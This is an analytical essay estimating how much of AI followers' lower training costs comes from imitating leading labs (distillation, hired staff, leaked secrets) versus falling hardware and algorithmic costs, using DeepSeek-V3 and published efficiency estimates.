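# How much of a follower's cheaper catch-up in AI comes from imitating the leader, and how much from falling costs

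## The question and the comparison it needs

When one company (the leader) builds an AI model with a new capability, other companies (followers) usually match it within months or a few years, and they usually report spending much less. All followers benefit from starting later, when computing is cheaper and researchers have published better training methods. A follower can also learn from the leader itself by hiring its engineers, training on text its model has written, or stealing its files. Governments weighing export controls and companies deciding what to keep secret want to know how much of the saving comes from each source, but people who have studied the question disagree considerably.

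Much of the argument goes back to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose technical report on its language model V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) gave a training cost of $5.576 million and claimed performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to train their models, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a single day.

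The gap between the leader's bill and the follower's doesn't measure the value of copying, because costs may also have fallen between the two projects. Some public statements come close to attributing the whole gap to copying. In an April 2026 memo covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios blamed mass querying of American models for foreign models that appear to match them at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) used the same phrase, "a fraction of the cost", about three Chinese companies that, by its account, had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic rightly compared this with the cost of developing the capabilities "independently", but didn't specify whether the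 independent developer is working today or when Anthropic did the work.

How much a follower pays depends a lot on when it trains its model. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats this as an ordinary case of training getting cheaper through better hardware and algorithms. So a tenfold difference in cost is not by itself evidence that the follower copied the leader.

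Some analysts doubt that copying accounts for most of a follower's progress, even where it plainly happens. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls training on a leader's outputs helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more guarded in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner said that public information does not make clear how significant the practice is, but that it is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor.

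### What the two bills count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also gives an estimate it calls "speculative", that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times as many. Dividing training compute by hardware price-performance, the number of FLOP a dollar buys, gives the training cost in dollars. The compute needed for a given capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods and data let a model reach the same level with fewer operations.

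Pilz and colleagues write performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where the hardware function *f*ₕ converts an investment of *i* dollars into compute, and the algorithmic function *f*ₐ converts that compute into performance. Both functions improve with time, so the investment needed to reach a given *p* falls.

The dollar figure that companies quote usually covers only the final training run, while development cost also includes experiments, failed runs, data and staff. DeepSeek's $5.576 million is the cost of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and its report states that this excludes prior research and trial runs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* makes the same point about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost tens of millions to train. If that had been the whole expense, it argues, Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions. In an extreme case, a Berkeley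 lab trained the reasoning model Sky-T1 for less than $450, according to Quanta Magazine, but it used another model's outputs, and the $450 excludes the cost of building that model.

Comparing a leader's development cost with a follower's final training run therefore gives an enormous ratio that means very little. The comparison also needs models with matching capabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* warns that Chinese developers treat benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) differently, which makes them look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are.

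### How knowledge gets from leader to follower

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. In the original technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Interconnects points out that a follower cannot do this through a commercial API (the interface through which software queries a company's model), because the API does not expose the necessary information. Followers instead collect the teacher's answers and train on them.

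A company can distil its own models. Google distils its light Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner notes, and DeepSeek distilled reasoning skill into V3 from its own R1 series. Distillation is evidence of imitation only when a follower trains on a leader's outputs, and whether DeepSeek also did this is disputed. Press reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected it, while DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), which reports the exchange, adds that the company did not publish its training data with the paper, so outsiders cannot check.

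Distillation also cannot reproduce a whole model. To do that, a thief needs the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, which Toner puts at several terabytes for a leading system. Algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished facts about how to design and train a model, are far smaller. They are often a few sentences long and commonly spread when researchers change employers. Developers used to publish many such facts. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues conclude that advances now spread mainly through leaks, job moves and parallel discovery.

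A follower also learns from the leader that something can be done. Epoch AI describes "four minute mile" effects, in which a breakthrough shows other developers that a goal is reachable and they put a lot of effort into it. Several developers followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

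### The developer nobody can observe

To separate these influences from the general fall in costs, imagine a third developer. It is as competent as the follower and starts at the same date. It has all public knowledge, but none of the leader's non-public knowledge and none of its models' outputs. This is the non-imitating entrant, and its cost splits the ratio into two factors:

leader's original cost ÷ follower's cost = time effect × imitation effect

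The time effect is the leader's original cost divided by what the entrant would pay at the later date. The imitation effect is what the entrant would pay divided by what the follower pays at that same date. Multiplying the two effects cancels the entrant's cost, so their product always equals the leader's original cost divided by the follower's cost.

In an invented example, the leader paid 100, the entrant would pay 13, and the follower pays 8. The whole ratio is 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5. The time effect is 100 ÷ 13, or about 7.7, and the imitation effect is 13 ÷ 8, or about 1.6. Anyone who reads the 12.5 as the value of copying overstates it by a factor of almost eight, and a model of an AI race that makes this mistake will far overstate how much secrecy helps preserve a lead.

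Even when all three costs are known, the share due to imitation depends on how it is calculated. The follower spends 92 units less than the leader, and imitation accounts for 5 of them, or about a twentieth. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, imitation accounts for about a fifth. If the follower lost access to the leader's material, its cost would rise by more than 60%. These figures all describe the same situation, which is a reason to report the two factors instead of percentages.

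Besides savings from the passage of time, the time effect includes savings from the follower's own ingenuity. These don't count as imitation because the entrant is by definition as competent as the follower. DeepSeek's V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o, which SemiAnalysis considers a long time in algorithmic improvement, so part of its low cost would have been available to any latecomer. But part of it came from DeepSeek's own engineering. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which used around twice the compute and performs significantly worse. It attributes the difference to architectural innovations that Llama lacks, some of which DeepSeek had developed itself.

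Nobody observes the entrant's cost, because every real developer has read the leader's announcements, interviewed its former staff, or trained on web data that includes chatbot text. Each method of splitting the saving therefore has to use a substitute for the entrant, and the quality of the answer depends mostly on how good that substitute is. The substitute may be an industry-wide trend in costs, a company with less access to the leader, a pair of small models of which only one had a teacher, or, where there is nothing better, an expert's judgement.

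### What the entrant is allowed to know

Two recent judgements show how easily the comparison shifts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and thirteen to fourteen if they could not "fast-follow". An Economist article carried as Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a lag of three to six months and cites Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, for the view that it could almost double without distillation. These sound like the same finding, but Khan takes away distillation alone. ChinaTalk's broader term is "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream, and it covers espionage, efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and even blog posts about promising techniques. Some of that is public knowledge. (Both figures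 are also lags in months, which do not convert directly into costs.)

Writers use at least three baselines, often without naming them. The narrowest removes only stolen or otherwise illicit material. It suits legal cases, but the line between licit and illicit is hard to draw. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body, separates authorised distillation from the adversarial kind. Toner describes the campaigns against American companies as breaches of contract, because they violated the companies' terms of service, and adds that recreating a competitor's training data could perhaps count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, states flatly that distillation is not illegal. Under this baseline, a company could change the size of the imitation effect by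 rewriting its terms of service, even if followers learned just as much from it as before.

The broadest baseline removes the leader altogether, including its publications and its proof that the technology works. That can make a very large difference. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not launched in 2022. If that is right, the entrant's cost on this baseline can hardly be given a number, because the entrant might never have started.

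The baseline in the definition above lies between these two. It removes non-public knowledge and model outputs but leaves everything the leader has published. "Imitation effect" without qualification means the effect measured against this baseline. The table shows what the entrant keeps on each baseline, using invented costs of 100 for the leader and 8 for the follower.

| | No illicit material | No non-public knowledge or outputs | No leader at all |
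|---|---|---|---|
| Paper the leader published | keeps it | keeps it | loses it |
| Engineer hired from the leader | keeps the engineer, unless files or trade secrets come too | keeps the general skill, loses the unpublished know-how | loses both |
| Chatbot text found on the open web | keeps it | loses it | loses it |
| Entrant's cost (invented) | 10 | 13 | 50 |
| Time effect × imitation effect | 10 × 1.25 | 7.7 × 1.6 | 2 × 6.25 |

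The engineer is hard to classify because her salary pays for both the skill of any good engineer, which the entrant also has, and her memory of what the leader tried and what failed. Payroll records don't separate the two.

Chatbot text on the open web is harder to classify because it is both public and a model output. It counts as imitation here because it carries capabilities that the leader paid to create. But a developer that trains on web pages picks up some of this text unintentionally and can hardly filter it all out. Any real company used to represent the entrant will therefore have imitated a little, so comparing a follower with that company will understate the effect of imitation. Someone who only wants to know what tighter control of API access could achieve might reasonably let the entrant train on this text.

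### When the two effects depend on each other

Even with a fixed baseline, the split between imitation and falling costs can depend on which is counted first. A fourth developer in the invented example could be a copier that has the leader's outputs on the day of release, but only that day's hardware and public methods, and pays 90. Copying then cuts the cost from 100 to 90, a factor of 1.1, and the passage of time cuts it from 90 to 8, a factor of 11.25. The product is again 12.5, but imitation accounts for a factor of 1.1 when copying is counted first and 1.6 when the later date's improvements are counted first. The two orders agree only if the early copier pays about 62.

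There are reasons to expect them to disagree. Copied data may be more useful to a developer with more compute, and a dollar buys more compute at a later date. Anthropic says that extracting capabilities at scale itself requires advanced chips. Epoch AI reports scores for models of different sizes that DeepSeek distilled from R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) scored 28.9%, and one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. This is only weak evidence that compute makes copied data more useful, since a bigger model would do better without distillation too. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes copied answers as the start of a long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so their value also depends on how well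 the follower can do those later steps.

Imitation could instead save the early copier more than the later one. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", which a developer short of chips buys because it cannot make equally good data itself. It adds that the gains can be massive for a developer that lacks a full training pipeline in some area. If copied data mostly replaces compute, it is worth most when compute is expensive. If the early copier's bill were 40 instead of 90, for instance, the imitation effect at the early date would be 2.5. Nobody has measured which case is more common.

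The same problem arises within the time effect, between hardware and methods. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed relative to the older LSTM by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These runs were tiny by commercial standards, but they suggest that a better method can be worth more to developers who can afford larger runs, in which case no single number describes its contribution.

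For imitation, the definition of the entrant settles the order because it fixes the date. The comparison takes the leader's material away from a developer that already has the follower's hardware and public methods. In the example, this gives 1.6, the right figure for how much more a follower would have to pay today if it could not imitate. The right figure for what the leader's outputs were worth to a rival on release day is 1.1, and an average of the two would answer neither question.

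## What hardware and public methods give every later entrant

Most of what a follower saves by arriving later comes from cheaper hardware and better public methods, and both gains compound. If a dollar buys *h* times as much computation each year, and the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, a developer who arrives *t* years late pays (*h* × *a*)ᵗ times less. Researchers roughly agree on *h*, but the published intervals for *a* that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1 to 300. The choice of *a* largely determines how much of a follower's saving can be attributed to copying.

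The usual figure for *h* is 1.3, based on Epoch AI data showing that the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by around 30% a year. At that rate, a two-year delay cuts the cost by about 40%, so hardware alone can't explain why a follower would pay a tenth of what the leader paid.

### Training the same capability with less computation

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of *a*, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later post-training that teaches it to follow instructions or to reason. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the result as a halving of the necessary compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year,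 which most writers round to 3×. Including hardware improvements, the gain is 3.5× a year. Mosaic's claim to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years is roughly consistent with this, since it works out at 3.2× a year.

The interval is probably too narrow. The statistical model behind it assumes that the quality of methods changes smoothly over time and is the same for every developer at any given date. A co-author of the paper now calls this assumption clearly false in a newsletter post for Epoch AI. Developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, in which case the data don't show which of the two made their models better. According to the post, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, and newer data widen the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

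Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to hold methods constant. They first needed a common scale of capability, because models max out most benchmarks within a year or two. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to the equation

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute *F*:

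*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute improves performance, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. When a developer trains several sizes of model with one recipe, *b* stays constant and the slope of the line gives *k*. Three of Meta's Llama families had enough data, and their average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year of that improvement with compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168)), which is the central estimate.

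The estimate rests on twelve models. The first Llama family alone gives 5×, Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, with intervals that together run from 1× to 50×. Extra compute improved capability unusually little in Llama 3.1, so more of the overall progress is attributed to methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why extra compute helped so little, and they are more suspicious of that family than of the other two. Epoch AI lists central estimates of 10× and 20× for two alternative approaches from the same paper.

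### What prices show

Most developers keep their training budgets secret but publish their prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used those prices to estimate efficiency in *The Price of Progress*. For each model, they took the lowest advertised price per token (a word or fragment of a word) between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running it. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Then they regressed the logarithm of the cost on the score and the date, so the coefficient on the date gives the yearly fall in price at a constant score.

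On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 5.3× a year across all models. Part of that fall may come from shrinking profit margins, so a second regression covered only open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. Their prices fell 4.6× a year, or 3.2× after dividing out the contribution of hardware (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×). On a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, prices fell 11.7× a year for all models but only 4.7× for open-weight ones, so margins can matter a lot.

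Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in the last step. They treat a 30% rise in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost, when it is a 23% fall, so they divide by 1.43 instead of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5×, well inside the interval. The choice of models affects the result more. Across all the open-weight observations for GPQA-Diamond, including the poor-value ones, prices fell only 1.2× a year before any adjustment for hardware.

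These are also the costs of running a model, whereas a follower has to pay to train one. A developer can make a model cheap to run by training a small one for much longer than usual, but this raises the cost of training.

Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates. The price-based rate gets half the weight, because Tadepalli needed a rate for how fast AI systems that do research become cheaper to run. The 2024 pre-training rate, an older estimate from image recognition (compute needs halving every nine months) and a much lower figure of about 1.1× a year get a sixth each. The average is 0.92 in natural logarithms, or 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. The 1.1× figure counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training. A large follower also benefits from improvements that depend on scale, and excluding the 1.1× figure raises the average to about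 3× a year.

All these figures capture post-training poorly, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. In the Epoch AI post, the author allows for post-training and guesses 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but warns that the guess might change from day to day.

### Catching up with a fixed target

Most of these rates are estimates of progress at the frontier, meaning how much further better methods take a developer with a large budget. Estimating this requires a counterfactual, because nobody trained an enormous model with 2012 methods. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the least training compute any developer has used to match a capability already reached. It can be calculated from release dates, scores and compute estimates, without a counterfactual, and is closer to what a follower experiences.

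An informal analysis from late 2025 measured catch-up directly, and Epoch AI lists it beside the other estimates at a median of 16× a year. Its author took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), the author found the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less compute than any before. The author then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these models' compute against their release dates, which gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that threshold fell.

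| Index threshold | Record-setting models | Months covered | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 29 | 16× |
| 15 | 6 | 28 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 28 | 9× |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 70× |
| 25 | 7 | 12 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 9 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 8 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 8 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 7 | 30,000× |
| 50, 55 and 60 | 2 each | 1 to 2 | 2×, 11× and 6× |

The median of these is 16×, and their geometric mean, with weights the author chose by judgement, is 57×. These two figures are the source of the "16× to 60×" that people quote. The author gave no weight to the last three thresholds, which have two models each, but gave the threshold at 45 as much weight as most of the others. Leaving out that threshold lowers the 57× to about 25×. The author's forecast for the following year was lower than the headline and much less certain, at 20× with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

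As a check, the author compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold reduction. At the 57× trend, a reduction of that size should take about seven months.

One commenter attributed the result to the inclusion of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had supposedly used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter argued that any developer would look efficient compared with those two, and that the result might not hold for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim but thought the drop in the average was large for so few data points.

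That seems fair, because some thresholds do depend on a single model. When record-setting models are removed one at a time, the rate at 40 points ranges from about 9× to 17,000×. The author conceded that nobody should trust the exact number. At most thresholds, the rate was still higher than the 3× the author had previously believed, and the commenter agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

The database also lacks usable compute figures for many proprietary models, including OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If o1 were in the data, the line at that level would start lower and fall more slowly.

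A second objection was that newer developers train with these benchmarks in mind, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Either would make a recent model look more capable for its compute than it is. The author accepted this as a limitation and did not correct for it.

The harder disagreement was about reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They need less training compute to reach a given score because they use more compute on every question. The author replied that reasoning is a better method, just as the Transformer was. The commenter answered that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the total cost of a capability. The author thought running costs were too small to matter for dangerous uses, citing a paper in which a successful cyberattack cost about $24, while the commenter thought they matter for ordinary commercial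 work.

The Qwen pair shows how much cost can shift from training to running. The newer model was eleven times cheaper to train, but by the author's estimate, running the full index cost about $38 with it, compared with $3.40 with the older one. Reasoning doesn't explain all of the training savings, since the two models performed similarly before any post-training.

The author and the commenter still made similar forecasts. Starting from a DeepSeek model that took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2025, the author expected the minimum compute needed to reach the same score to fall twentyfold in a year, and the commenter expected it to fall about thirteenfold.

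### Whether the gap measures imitation

If public methods improve by 3× to 6× a year and followers catch up at 16× to 60×, the difference could be what followers take from leaders, but it may not be.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Rate per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | 6× | 1–50× |
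| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running open models, net of hardware | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four rates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Epoch AI | One author's guess, with post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Catch-up analysis | Least compute to reach a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (forecast) |

Much of the gap has explanations that don't involve a leader's secrets. The low figures mostly describe pre-training, while the high ones include the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI puts at roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on benchmarks like GPQA. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain is 3.2× a year. Multiplied by the historical 3×, it gives between 9× and 10×, already most of the way to the median catch-up rate. (Some followers learned how to build reasoning models by imitating, but an entrant with only public knowledge would have got at least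 part of this gain.)

The catch-up method also keeps only the model with the lowest compute at each point, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to set the trend. The author found and corrected a few such errors, which had pushed an early version of the result to around 200×.

Catch-up also includes a company matching its own earlier model. Both models in the Qwen comparison came from Alibaba, and whatever Alibaba learned from its own earlier work is not imitation in the sense used here.

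A deeper mismatch is that imitation need not behave like a yearly rate. The imitation effect is a ratio between two costs at one date. Suppose public methods improve by 3× a year and copying the leader saves a further factor of 4, once. A follower half a year behind then needs about 7 times less compute than the leader did, which annualises to 48×. A follower two years behind needs 36 times less, which annualises to 6×. Both followers saved the same factor of 4 by copying, so their annual rates differ only because one was further behind.

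The catch-up data show this pattern, with 9× to 16× for the three thresholds whose records span more than two years and 17× or more for those spanning 7 to 13 months. Imitation could be the one-off factor, but so could an inefficient first model or the switch to reasoning. The thresholds with the longer records are also the easy ones, so progress may simply be faster for harder capabilities.

The gap gives only a very wide range for the savings from imitation. For a follower seven months behind, as DeepSeek's V3 was behind GPT-4o, dividing 16× by 6× and scaling to seven months leaves a factor of 1.8 for imitation, while dividing 60× by 3× leaves 5.7. Because the gap includes so much besides imitation, these factors are only loose upper limits on how much compute copying saved in the training run. They don't cover savings in experiments, because the data count only the compute that went into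 the released model.

### Copying inside the public trend

The gap is an upper limit only if the lower rates include no imitation, and they may include some. Gundlach and colleagues note that the broad definition of algorithmic progress in their price study could include distillation. They found that prices fell 31× a year for models with the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond and only 1.7× for those with the lowest. They suggest that developers of strong models may use distillation more, or mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the model for each token. If a follower made its model cheap by training it on a leader's answers, the savings count as technical progress in the price index.

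Other work reports much larger price falls, from 9× to 900× a year before any adjustment. Tadepalli attributes these partly to developers spending more on training, including training a teacher model, to get a small model that is cheap to run.

Estimates of training compute have a similar weakness. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the contribution of the teacher's training looks like an efficiency gain. The effect can be large. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

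Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their main analysis for this reason, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remain. The catch-up analysis argues that the exclusion is wrong anyway, because future developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. That is a good argument for predicting how fast a capability spreads, but it doesn't apply to an entrant that doesn't imitate, which would have to pay for its own teacher model.

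The same author reports that adding distilled models back into the *Rosetta Stone* analysis barely changes the results. Either distillation has little effect on that trend or the exclusion missed most distilled models, and the published data don't show which.

If the measured fall in costs includes savings from developers copying one another, it overstates the effect of time and understates the effect of imitation. Suppose measured costs fall 4× a year, but would fall only 3× a year if developers didn't use anyone else's outputs. For a follower two years behind, the measured trend gives a time effect of 16× when the correct figure is 9×, so the estimated imitation effect is too low by a factor of about 1.8.

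### Smaller developers inherit less

A single yearly rate also doesn't show who benefits. The earlier comparison of Transformers with the older LSTM design comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text, rather than fitting trends to historical models.

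Most improvements saved little compute. Newer activation functions, normalisation and optimisers each reduced it by less than a factor of 2, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7×, but the measured gain from the combined change, from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, was 7.9×. At a more demanding level of accuracy, the same change gave a gain of 29×. The gain therefore depends on the amount of compute. A result that took compute *C* with the old method takes *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) with the new one, where *f*(*C*) is the gain, and for some methods *f*(*C*) grows with *C*.

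They extrapolated this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023. There the move from LSTMs to early Transformers is worth 352×. A better balance between model size and quantity of data, known as Chinchilla scaling, adds 3.7×, and everything that works equally well at all scales adds 2.6×. The total is about 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year, and on a logarithmic scale the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total over the same period might be only 20×. That is about 1.3× a year, no faster than hardware. (Tadepalli's figure of 1.1× comes from the 2.6× alone.)

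For a university group that can only afford to match small models, public methods have cut costs by far less than the headline rates. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an entrant at that scale would get nearly all of the scale-dependent gains even without imitating the leader.

Even a large entrant gains efficiency over the leader only from methods the leader wasn't already using. A developer that released a model in 2023 was already using Transformers, so its follower in 2025 saves nothing by using them too. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger Transformers that use mixture-of-experts. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. The historical efficiency gain of 3× a year includes the switch away from LSTMs, which is one reason to doubt that it describes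 a follower today.

These experiments were small, though. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the results are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues find that the two scale-dependent changes keep their majority share when the measured difference in scaling is raised or lowered by 25%, but the exact multipliers are less robust. Their analysis also stops at 2023 and includes no tests of training data. The Epoch AI post describes a more recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and its author thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A late entrant gets that benefit only if the data, or the method for producing them, are public.

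### Why falling costs don't close the gap

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability, and the performance effect is that the same spending yields higher performance. The leader benefits from the performance effect as much as anyone and usually has the most to invest, so it can keep reaching new capabilities first while old ones spread.

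The figures from Ho and colleagues allow a rough calculation. On their scale, frontier models improve by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A developer with constant compute gains about 0.3 units a year from better methods alone. With a constant dollar budget, it gains roughly another 0.04 from cheaper hardware. The cost of any fixed capability then falls by a factor of almost eight every year for a follower with that budget, but the follower still falls about 0.2 units further behind the frontier each year.

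The 0.3 figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and at the top of that range the follower would almost keep pace. If methods help large training runs more than small ones, the leader's performance effect is the larger of the two effects and the gap widens faster. At the central estimates, a follower that relies only on public progress would have to raise its spending about 3.5× a year to stay the same distance behind.

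## Comparing costs at the same date

The simplest improvement on the naive ratio is to compare what the follower pays with what other developers would pay for the same capability on the same date. Cheaper hardware and better public methods lower both costs, so their effects cancel out. A new entrant that doesn't imitate the leader is hypothetical, but its cost lies between two costs of the actual leader.

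The higher one is what the leader originally paid. The entrant should pay less than that, since it starts later, with cheaper chips and more published research. The lower one is what the leader would pay to build the same model again today. The entrant should pay more than that, because the leader has the same chips and public methods plus everything it has learned and not published. Dividing each cost by the follower's gives bounds on the imitation effect:

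leader's cost today ÷ follower's cost ≤ imitation effect ≤ leader's original cost ÷ follower's cost

In the invented example, the leader paid 100, the entrant would pay 13 and the follower pays 8. If the leader could now repeat its work for 10, the imitation effect lies between 1.25 and 12.5. The true value is 1.6, but someone who knew only the leader's and follower's costs couldn't tell that it was near the bottom of the range.

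The lower bound gets weaker as the leader's unpublished methods get better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute. Many cut compute by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2, and occasionally one by 10. If the leader has one unpublished method worth a factor of 2, it would pay 6.5 where the entrant pays 13, and the lower bound drops to 0.8. A follower can always ignore what it has copied, so the true effect should be at least 1 anyway, and a lower bound of 0.8 adds no information.

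### What has to match

The bounds hold only if the developers are equally competent, reach the same capability and count the same costs. The upper bound also assumes that today's public methods are at least as good as the leader's private methods were at the time. That assumption is safe after several years but not after six months, when the entrant's only certain gain is about 14% more computation per dollar.

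Comparing the follower with a different company from the same period doesn't involve the leader's secrets, but it makes it harder to hold the two companies' competence equal. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares DeepSeek's V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier. V3's final run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while Llama's took 30.84 million on the more powerful H100, about eleven times as many. V3 also scored higher on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

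None of that factor of eleven has to come from copying. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama activates all 405 billion, eleven times as many. Training compute is roughly proportional to activated parameters multiplied by tokens, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text, so the difference in design accounts for nearly all of the gap. DeepSeek's report cites versions of the design published in 2017 and 2021, so an entrant could have used it too. The gap also depends heavily on which model V3 is compared with, and is only about twofold for Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B.

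Prices are a poor measure of costs. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times the $2.2 that DeepSeek charged for R1 at the same time, but Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's larger profit margin. The cost of a final training run is also an incomplete measure, because it excludes experiments. Epoch AI found that final runs use a minority of research compute at all three companies it could examine, so a follower could save a lot on experiments by copying the leader without making its final run any cheaper.

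### DeepSeek-V3 and the cost curve

Nearly all of V3's $5.576 million went to pre-training, which took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000, or about $10,000.

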